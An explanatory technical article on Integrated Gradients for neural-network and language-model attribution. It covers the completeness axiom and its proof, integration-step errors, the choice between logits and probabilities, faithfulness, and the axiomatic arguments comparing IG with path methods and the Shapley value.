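# Integrated Gradients and the completeness axiom: what adding up guarantees and what it leaves open about a token's influence

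## What does Integrated Gradients compute?

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network by giving every number in the network's input a score, or attribution. The scores add up to the difference between the network's output on that input and its output on a reference input, the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on image classifiers, text models and a model of molecules. IG is one of the path methods, which collect gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still describes it as the most widely used of them.

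In one of their 2017 applications, Sundararajan and colleagues used IG on a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The words "how many" got high scores where the model predicted a number, which matched the rules that people write by hand for this task. The word "charles" got a high score where the model predicted a yes/no answer, and they took this as a sign of an undesirable correlation in the model. They used the word's high score to infer what the word did to the prediction. Most readers of attribution maps make the same inference, and whether it is justified depends on what the score measures.

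### The function and its inputs

For attribution, a trained network is a function F that takes n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number. Real networks return many, so the analyst has to pick one. A language model produces a logit, an unbounded score, for each token in its vocabulary as the next piece of text. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The analyst chooses a token, and F can be that token's logit, probability, or log probability.

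The three do not change in proportion to one another. With only two options, raising the gap between their logits from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the favoured one from 0.50 to 0.88, but the same increase from 4 to 6 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.998. The 2017 paper defines F with outputs between 0 and 1, like a probability, but many later works, including *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), define IG on the logit.

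A word's IG score is defined only for a particular F, and the choice of F affects which words rank highest. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran IG on the language model OLMoE-1B-7B for 120 factual questions, changing only F, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. Some disagreement is expected, because a word that raises every logit in the vocabulary by the same amount raises the chosen token's logit but doesn't change its probability.

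IG has to change its inputs gradually, which is impossible with words, so for text it works on the vectors that represent them. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each, called its embedding. The rest of the network receives these embeddings. If each embedding has 4,096 dimensions, a ten-token sentence enters as 40,960 numbers, and IG returns one score for each. The analyst then combines the scores for each token's dimensions into a single token score, most simply by adding them.

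### The attribution problem

Sundararajan and colleagues defined an attribution for F at an input x, relative to a baseline x', as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). They justified using a baseline by observing that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare the outcome, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without it. They used a black image as the baseline for images and all-zero embeddings for text.

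This definition specifies the format of the answer but doesn't define "contribution". The three authors could find no empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the data. So they started from axioms, which are properties any acceptable method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

### Where the plain gradient fails

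The obvious starting point is the gradient, whose i-th entry, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. In a linear model, this entry is the coefficient of xᵢ.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the linear case with two investments and the capital they produce after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar would produce more in the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produced 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. These contributions are the gradient entries multiplied by the amounts invested. For any linear model with a baseline of zero, the same product gives each input's contribution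 to the output.

Neural networks are not linear, and their slopes change from place to place. The standard counterexample, from the 2017 paper, has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with slope 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused this. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and so is the gradient times the input. The same can happen in a classifier that already gives its answer a probability near 1. A small change to any one word then barely affects the output, even though the words together produced it. This is usually called saturation.

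### The formula

IG replaces the gradient at the input with the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα

The point x' + α(x − x') lies on that line. At α = 0 it is the baseline, at α = 1 it is the real input, and at α = 0.5 every feature is halfway between its baseline and real values. The partial derivative is the slope of F with respect to feature i at that point. Integrating over α from 0 to 1 averages these slopes, and software approximates the average from a finite number of points. The factor in front of the integral is the difference between feature i's real and baseline values, so a feature whose value equals its baseline value always scores 0.

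For the saturated function, the point on the line is 2α. The slope there is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. The distance from the baseline to the input is 2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the function's full increase between them.

When a function has two inputs, Integrated Gradients divides the change in output between them. Let F = x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both coordinates equal α, so the slope grows steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance x₁ moves, which is 1, gives x₁ a score of 1/2. The same calculation gives x₂ a score of 1/2. The two scores add up to 1, the change in F. The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees this match for the functions that ordinary networks compute.

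### Four things "influence" can mean

Someone who says that a word influenced an output may have any of several quantities in mind.

- *Local sensitivity* is how fast the output changes when a feature moves slightly from its actual value.
- The *removal effect* is the change in output when one token takes its baseline value and the rest of the text stays as it is.
- The *substitution effect* is the change in output when another word takes the token's place. ReAGent, one of the methods compared in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), scores tokens this way, using plausible alternatives.
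- A *share of a total* is the part of F(x) − F(x') that some rule of division assigns to the feature.

The two small functions are enough to show that all four differ. The table uses a baseline of 0 throughout and a substitute value of 3, and each effect is the original output minus the altered output.

| Quantity | x in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2 | x₁ in x₁x₂, at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | 0 | 1 |
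| Removal effect | 1 | 1 |
| Substitution effect | 0 | −2 |
| Share of the total, by IG | 1 | 1/2 |

IG gives each feature a share of the change in output. With only one feature, that share equals the effect of removing it, because removal undoes the whole change. With two features, the share and the removal effect can differ. Ancona and colleagues show that the removal effect is also a distance multiplied by an average slope, but only the removed feature moves while the others keep their real values. In the product x₁x₂, this means x₂ stays at 1, the slope for x₁ is 1 all the way, and removing x₁ takes away the full output. IG moves both features together, so x₂ is well below its real value for most of the path, which lowers the average slope for x₁.

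The most useful quantity depends on the reader's purpose, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that people usually want to know what happens when a feature is removed or changed substantially, and that a gradient is a good guide to this only where the model is close to linear over a change of that size. The "charles" finding is an example. Anyone who calls the word a trigger for yes/no answers is predicting that the model would answer differently, or at least less confidently, without it. That prediction is about removing or replacing the word, but the evidence for it was the share of the change in output that Integrated Gradients assigned to the word.

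### Faithfulness, and a shortcut to it

A good explanation is usually called faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with them, but the highlights would not show how the model reached any answer. For the same reason, they reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because a person who finds a heat map sensible is judging its plausibility. They also argue that we should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any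 explanation simpler than the model will lose something.

Nobody can directly observe a model's reasoning process and compare the scores with it, so researchers rely on proxies, as Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Different proxies can lead to different verdicts. One common test deletes the top-scoring tokens to see whether the model loses confidence in its prediction, and another keeps only those tokens to see whether the prediction survives. In Madsen and colleagues' definition, scores are faithful with respect to a stated family of interventions, whose effects they must predict within some tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for the altered inputs. For token scores, then, faithfulness is the degree to which they reflect how the model produces its output, as judged by a stated intervention or a known ground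 truth. The same scores can do well on one intervention and badly on another. In the product example, the plain gradient predicts the removal effect exactly and IG is off by half, whereas in the saturated example the gradient fails.

Some published work relies on the axioms to treat IG's scores as faithful. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, studied eight models that judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They compared the words people cited when explaining the models' decisions with the words IG scored highly, which they described as the portions that "actually influenced the models' decisions". They chose IG because, they wrote, its attributions are "axiomatically both interpretable and faithful", citing the 2017 paper. They added that the field had no consensus on methods and that another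 faithful method could replace IG. On one of their measures, BERT-base agreed with people best, with a correlation 0.21 above that of randomly paired explanations, compared with 0.04 for RoBERTa-large. This ranking shows how closely the models' decisions match human expectations only if IG scores track the words' influence on those decisions; otherwise, it shows only how closely the models' IG scores match human expectations.

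The axioms alone cannot supply that condition. Sarpong and Commey observe that IG's completeness (the property that the scores sum to F(x) − F(x')) is a theorem about the method and involves no hypothesis about any particular architecture or dataset. It holds whether or not removing a word has the effect on the network that the word's score suggests. A smaller difficulty is that Prasad and colleagues used the absolute values of the scores, which generally do not sum to F(x) − F(x'). For example, scores of 3 and −2 account for a change of 1, but their absolute values add up to 5.

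The 2017 paper claimed less: it offered the axioms as a way to rule out artefacts of the attribution method, and its conclusion acknowledged that it had not addressed interactions between input features or the logic the network uses. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and x₁x₂ is about the simplest example.

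## Why do the scores add up?

Integrated Gradients follows the output along the line from the baseline to the input and divides each small change among the features. The small changes add up to the total change, so the scores do too. This property is called completeness. Ancona and colleagues note that it is also called "summation to delta" and "efficiency".

### The proof

A single number, α, fixes the position on the line, so the output along the line is a function of α alone:

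g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x'))

At the ends of the line, g(0) = F(x') and g(1) = F(x). As α increases, feature i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x'ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at a rate equal to each feature's speed times its slope, summed over the features:

g'(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x'). On the right, the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, and the integral of the i-th term is the definition of IGᵢ. Therefore

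Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x')

For the earlier example x₁x₂, we have g(α) = α² and g'(α) = 2α. Each feature contributes half of that rate, so each scores 1/2.

The proof does not need the line to be straight, so other path methods add up for the same reason.

### Networks with kinks

The fundamental theorem of calculus holds only if F is smooth enough that integrating its slope gives its total change. A ReLU has no derivative at 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore required F only to be continuous and to have a derivative almost everywhere, meaning that the points without one take up no volume.

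Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere. IG averages the slope, so it would give the function's only input a score of 0 even though the output changes by 1. A more realistic example is max(x₁, x₂), a kind of function some pooling layers compute. It has a kink wherever the two inputs are equal. Those points form a diagonal with no area, but the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along it, so the derivatives in the IG formula don't exist anywhere on the path.

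Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions that are Lipschitz continuous and have a derivative at almost every point on the path. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. ReLU networks are Lipschitz continuous because they combine finitely many linear maps and ReLUs, each with limited steepness. They also meet the second condition unless the path runs along a kink. A path that only crosses kinks does so at finitely many points, which don't affect the integral.

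### What the property is for

Sundararajan and colleagues made a modest claim for completeness, calling it a sanity check that the method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They said this was clearly desirable when people use a model's output as a number, such as an insurance premium estimated from credit data. If the model sets a customer's premium 300 dollars above the baseline's, the scores add up to exactly 300 dollars.

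"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies Integrated Gradients to a chemistry model. For one molecule, it reports that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. Percentages like these need a known total. Completeness ensures that the attributions add up to approximately the prediction score, as long as the output at the baseline is close to zero.

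*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) disputes that a measure of influence must add up. It cites game theory work on two power indices, which measure how much say each player has in a joint decision. Only one of them satisfies completeness, and which one is appropriate depends on how statistically independent the players are. The product x₁x₂ supports the objection. Its two removal effects sum to 2 when the output is 1, yet each correctly gives the change in output from removing that input.

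### Computing the integral

Software replaces the integral with a finite sum. The version that Sundararajan and colleagues gave divides the path into m equal steps and uses the slope at the end of each:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x'))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

For x₁x₂, the slope rises steadily along the path, so its value at the end of a step is higher than its average over the step. With 10 steps, the sampled slopes for x₁ are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and their average is 0.55 instead of 0.5.

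| Where the slope is sampled | Steps | Score of each feature | Sum | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of each step | 10 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| End of each step | 20 | 0.525 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Middle of each step | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

The midpoints give the exact answer because the slope here changes linearly with α, so its value in the middle of a step equals its average over that step. For most networks, no simple rule is exact.

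The completeness gap is the difference between the computed sum and F(x) − F(x'). Checking it takes little compute, because finding the true difference requires only two runs of the model. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the size of the gap equals the error in the numerical integral of g'. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation shows how to return the gap along with the scores.

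Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference, and advised developers to check the sum and add steps if it was further off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for their translation model, which they described as highly nonlinear. For language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen, chosen after measuring how the gap between the sum and the true difference changed from 100 to 1,500 steps.

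A fixed number of steps can still fail on particular texts. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, measured the gap for 100 news texts on BERT-large, a language model they used as a classifier. More than 60 texts came within 5% by 100 steps, and 98 by 1,000. But adding steps sometimes made the gap larger, and even at 5,000 steps some texts had gaps of over 700% of the true difference. (A percentage like this can also be large because the true difference is small.)

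Makino and colleagues traced the problem to the gradient, which was close to zero along most of the path and changed sharply in a few narrow places. For one text, a large spike appeared with 870 steps but not with 270. Normalisation layers, which rescale a model's internal vectors, are one source of such spikes. The resulting errors were concentrated on a few features, so they could change which words stood out. Makino and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps for each text separately until the gap is small enough.

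### The sum depends on the chosen output

Completeness holds for whatever number the analyst chooses as F, so the same prediction has several correct totals. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens whose logits are both 0 at the baseline, and 6 and 2 at the real input. The IG scores would sum to the increase in F, which is 6 for the favoured token's logit, 0.482 for its probability (from 0.5 to 0.982) and 0.675 for its log probability.

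The three sets of scores are not always proportional to one another. For example, an input that adds 10 to both logits scores 10 when F is the logit and 0 when F is the probability, and both sets of scores add up.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, use this kind of case to argue for explaining probabilities rather than logits. The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities but very different logit gradients, and explanations of the logit would then differ between the networks. Lerma and Lucas accept that logits may suit methods that use only the gradient at the input, because saturation affects those methods more than it affects IG. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice between logits and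 probabilities as debated.

### One equation for many scores

Completeness is a single equation, but a text with n tokens has n unknown scores. For a ten-token sentence, someone could pick nine scores at random and choose the tenth to make the total right.

Suppose a classifier gives "the film was dull" a 0.9 probability of being a negative review and gives the baseline 0.1. The scores must then sum to 0.8, as they do in all three rows of this invented example.

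| Scores | the | film | was | dull | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible set | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| An equal split | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The plausible set with 0.63 moved from "dull" to "the" | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The equal split takes two runs of the model and a division. It contains no information about individual words, yet its completeness gap is zero. The last row adds a constant c to one score and subtracts it from another, which leaves the sum unchanged however large c is.

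Integrating real gradients doesn't rule out such shifts. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) considers x₁x₂ along a path that circles the boundary of the unit square n times clockwise, then follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The scores for x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 + n and 0.5 − n. With 100 loops they are 100.5 and −99.5, which still sum to 1. IG avoids this because its formula specifies the straight line, but completeness doesn't require that path.

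Some researchers nevertheless use completeness to measure faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey observe that every complete method passes such a test trivially, and so would the equal split. A ranking can also be useful without a meaningful total. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method for ranking parts of a language model in which adding the same constant to every score changes the sum but does not affect anything the method computes.

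### What a small gap can hide

The gap tests the arithmetic only for the total, because errors in individual scores can cancel. Take F = x₁² − x₂² + x₃, with input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. The exact scores are 1, −1 and 1. Approximating them with ten steps, using the slope at the end of each step, gives 1.1, −1.1 and 1. The sum is exactly right, although two of the three scores are off by 10%.

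A more direct check is to recompute the scores with more steps and see whether they change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather and climate models, reports both the completeness gap and the correlation between its scores and those computed with twice as many steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides a network's output among the routes through it. On 1,012 images of the digit 3, the completeness gap was below 1% even at the smallest number of steps tried, but the paper also compared each route's contribution with its value at 512 steps before treating the error as negligible.

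A stable ranking of tokens doesn't guarantee a small gap either. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explained a language model's uncertainty about an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a variant of IG that samples baselines and points on the path. In four constructed cases with an all-zero baseline, taking more samples hardly changed the order of the tokens (the median rank correlation was 0.98), yet the median gap was 0.64.

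They also found a case in which the sum was accurate for the wrong comparison. Adding a test result to a medical question lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. They wanted to explain that drop using the question without the result as the baseline. IG requires both inputs to have the same number of positions, so they rearranged the shorter question to fit. This changed the model's output on it so much that the drop became an increase of 0.0026. The IG scores summed to 0.0027, a gap of about 0.00001. Anyone who checked only the gap would have accepted an explanation of a tiny increase in uncertainty when the test result had caused a large decrease.

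Computing the integral exactly does not necessarily make the explanation better. Feng and colleagues designed networks whose logits are polynomials in their inputs, which let them compute the IG integral exactly, up to rounding, from only eight points. On the same networks, the exact scores and ordinary IG scores performed nearly identically in tests that removed or kept the highest-scoring parts of the input. Feng and colleagues also caution that exact integration doesn't guarantee that an explanation will agree with a known ground truth.

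### IG-Lens, where the sum is always exact

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides a predicted token's probability among a language model's layers instead of among input words. Each layer passes on a vector called a hidden state, and the model turns the last one into probabilities. IG-Lens applies this final step to earlier hidden states too, which gives the probability the token would have if the model stopped there. The path starts at an average hidden state and visits the hidden states of the chosen layers in order. Each layer's score is the change in probability along the part of the path that ends at its hidden state.

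If the probability is 0.1 at the baseline, 0.3 at one layer, 0.8 at the next and 0.9 at the end, the scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. They sum to 0.9 − 0.1 because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The default version of IG-Lens adds up observed changes in probability instead of gradients, so the intermediate values within each interval cancel in the same way. The sum is therefore exact for any number of steps, apart from rounding. Nguyen confirmed that 4 and 64 steps gave the same total on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

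The scores would still add up even if the intermediate values were meaningless. Replacing a middle layer's hidden state with random numbers would change the scores of that layer and the next, but not the total, which depends only on the two ends of the path.

Nguyen uses the scores to find an "onset layer", the earliest layer by which a set fraction of the token's probability has appeared. In the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", the onset was layer 12 for "capital" and layer 16 for "anoi", the second piece of "Hanoi". These values depend on which layers the analyst includes, since each layer's score also includes the changes from any skipped layers just before it. Layer 12 was the earliest included here, so its score of 0.96 for "capital" covers everything up to that point, and no token could have had an earlier onset.

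IG-Lens also leaves out any contribution a layer makes through the layers above it. Nguyen presents this as a tradeoff for an exact sum and says that anyone who wants a layer's total causal effect should use another method.

Nguyen states that the completeness checks show the method computes what it is supposed to, but not that the onset layer is meaningful. To test whether the layer is meaningful, Nguyen proposes ablation, which means disabling a layer or replacing its output. If the prediction forms at the onset layer, disrupting that layer should lower the token's probability more than disrupting other layers does. The paper reports no results from this test.

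## Is Integrated Gradients the only method that meets its axioms?

Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so the argument for Integrated Gradients rests mainly on its other axioms. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues argued that these axioms rule out every other method that uses a single path. Their argument had two gaps, which later authors closed by adding assumptions. Anyone who rejects those assumptions can reasonably choose another method.

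### Why axioms rather than tests

Sundararajan and colleagues considered two kinds of test for image models. One, similar to the deletion test for tokens, randomly alters the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the model's confidence falls. But the altered images can look unnatural, and confidence may fall simply because the training data contained nothing like them.

In the other test, people draw a box around the object, and the tester measures how much of the attribution lies inside it. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also highlighted pixels on the leaf. If the model uses the leaf as evidence, the test penalizes IG for correctly highlighting those pixels.

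"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses axioms because tests that alter inputs couldn't separate a bad attribution method from other causes of a poor result. Anyone can check by proof whether a method satisfies an axiom for all networks, without altering any inputs.

### The axioms besides completeness

- *Sensitivity (a)*: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not 0. The plain gradient breaks this rule on the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where it is 0.
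- *Sensitivity (b)*, also called dummy: a feature that never affects the output scores 0. In F = x₁², for example, x₂ must score 0.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. A network that computes 2x and one that computes x + x must give x the same score.
- *Linearity*: the scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores. If a word scores 0.4 in one network and 0.2 in another, it scores 0.3 in the network that averages their outputs.
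- *Symmetry preservation*: two features score the same if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. In F = (x₁ + x₂)², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ must score the same.

IG meets all five axioms. It uses only the gradients of F, which don't depend on how the network is implemented. A feature that never affects the output has a gradient of 0 everywhere, so its attribution is 0. The integral of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the integrals, so attributions for a weighted sum of functions combine with the same weights. If F is symmetric in two features that are equal at both the baseline and the input, they stay equal along the straight line, so their gradients and attributions are equal too.

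Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness if unchanged features also score 0. IG meets both conditions, so if only x₁ differs from its baseline value, x₁ must receive the whole difference F(x) − F(x'). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness alone doesn't guarantee that unchanged features score 0. For example, a method that always gives the whole difference to x₁ is complete, but it breaks sensitivity (a) when changing x₂ alone changes the output.

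The extra axioms exclude many methods that add up. The equal split fails sensitivity (b), because it gives a share to words the model ignores. DeepLIFT, an earlier method, fails implementation invariance. Inside the network, it replaces each slope with a ratio: the change in a unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in what enters the unit. Sundararajan and colleagues compared two networks that always agree:

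f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output of both networks rises from 0 to 1. In f, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so the ratio of the ReLU's output change to its input change is 1/2, and DeepLIFT's scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, that value rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. Both pairs sum to 1, but they differ even though f and g compute the same function. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

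### From sharing costs to scoring features

These axioms come from economics, from the problem of dividing the cost of a joint project. In that setting, xᵢ is one participant's demand, F(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands, and a score is a participant's share of the cost. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. According to *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (2009), Billera, Heath and Raanan first applied it in 1978, to set telephone rates that divided the cost of the service among its users. In 1982 two pairs of economists restated the theory's axioms in terms of costs and prices. With a baseline of zero, the IG formula is the same as the Aumann–Shapley formula.

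The 2017 argument for IG has two steps. The first leads from the axioms to path methods, which all have the form

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂γᵢ × γ'ᵢ(α) dα

where γ(α) is the point reached at stage α, and γ'ᵢ(α) is the speed of feature i there. On a straight line, that speed is always xᵢ − x'ᵢ, which gives IG. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, had proved that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. (A method is additive if the shares for two costs added together are the sums of the separate shares.) Sundararajan and colleagues carried the theorem over to networks. They stated that only path methods always satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance.

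The second step uses symmetry to pick the straight line. Lerma and Lucas illustrate it with F = x₁x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of x₁ is the area under the path, and the score of x₂ is the area above it, within the unit square. On the curve x₂ = x₁², these areas are 1/3 and 2/3. The feature that lags behind scores higher because most of its increase happens when the other is already high. But x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable in F, so they should get the same score. For any path on which one of two such features gets ahead of the other, Sundararajan and colleagues construct a similar product for which the two scores differ. They concluded that only the straight line preserves symmetry.

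### Where the argument fails

Costs behave more simply than networks do, as Lundstrom and colleagues showed by comparing the assumptions.

| | Friedman's cost-sharing problem | Attribution in neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising an input | The output never falls | The output can rise or fall |
| Baseline | Zero | Any input |
| Scores | Never negative | Positive or negative |
| Slopes of F | Change continuously | Can jump |

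Because of these differences, Friedman's theorem doesn't carry over, and the claim built on it is false. The counterexample from Lundstrom and colleagues uses the function x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Their path runs from the baseline through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the input. On the first leg, the output stays at 0. On the second, x₁ rises from 0 to 1 while x₂ is 1, so x₁ gets a score of 1. On the third, x₂ returns to 0 while x₁ is 1, so x₂ gets a score of −1. The scores sum to 0, as completeness requires, and the method meets all four axioms. But x₂ gets a negative score even though its value is the same in the input and the baseline, and a negative share would be unacceptable when dividing a cost. Friedman's theorem doesn't cover this path because x₂ rises and then falls, and the theorem applies only to paths on which no feature reverses direction.

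Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity to exclude such detours. If the output never falls while features move from their baseline values towards their real ones, no feature may have a negative score. In the example, only x₁ needs to move and the product stays at 0 throughout, so the score of −1 violates the axiom.

They replaced the economists' assumptions with this axiom and proved that the methods satisfying it, along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b), are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, which use paths where no feature reverses direction. They extended the result to networks with ReLUs, provided the paths don't run along kinks. Anyone who reads a negative score as evidence that a word lowered the output can easily accept the added axiom.

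The symmetry step has a different flaw. Symmetry preservation constrains the path only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, so it preserves symmetry but isn't IG. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives another example, in which feature i at stage α has covered a fraction α^p of the distance from its baseline value to its input value, where p is the square of that distance.

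For x₁x₂ with input (1, 0.5) and a baseline of zeros, the exponents are 1 and 0.25. This path gives x₁ a score of 0.4 and x₂ a score of 0.1, while IG gives each 0.25. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger axiom that links the scores for mirror-image inputs such as (2, 1) and (1, 2), and found that it still allowed paths other than IG's. The original axiom would rarely apply in a language model, because two embedding dimensions seldom have identical values, let alone interchangeable roles.

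Lerma and Lucas called their own path artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight line without justification. Other papers have offered reasons to abandon it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to remove noise from the scores, and includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that straight paths can produce flawed attributions and instead follow geodesics, which are shortest paths in a curved space. When the path depends on the model, linearity can fail, because two networks and their sum may each have a different path.

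### The Shapley value

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged an alternative to IG that averages over several paths, the Shapley value. It switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their real ones, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages these changes over every possible order. Each order is a monotone path made of straight segments, so with n features there are n! paths. The Shapley value meets every axiom described so far, including non-decreasing positivity.

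The Shapley value can still disagree sharply with IG. One example is F = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of the two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line from baseline to input, x₂ is always three times x₁, so the minimum is always x₁. The slope is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and so are the IG scores. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can switch from their baseline values to their actual values. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ switches, so x₂ gets the whole increase of 1. In the reverse order, x₁ gets it, so each input averages 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues described a preference for either answer as "somewhat subjective".

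The two methods differ in how much of an input they change at a time. Sprumont (2005), in *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann–Shapley Cost‐Sharing Method*, describes Aumann–Shapley prices as the Shapley value of a game in which every unit of every good is a separate player. In the example, x₁ would be one player and x₂ three. If the four units arrive in random order, the x₁ unit comes first a quarter of the time and raises the minimum otherwise, so x₁ scores 3/4 and x₂ scores 1/4. As the units get smaller, the path given by a random order stays closer to the straight line, and the scores approach IG's 1 and 0.

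Sundararajan and colleagues had practical objections to switching whole features. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 features, so switching them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the model, while IG needs far fewer gradient calls. They also speculated that mixtures of real and baseline features could produce misleading scores, because some mixtures would be very different from anything in the training data. For text, though, switching whole features may seem more natural, because a sentence can't contain a tenth of a word.

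### Four ways to single out IG

The repaired axioms allow both IG and the Shapley value, so distinguishing them requires further assumptions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that any one of four sets of assumptions is enough.

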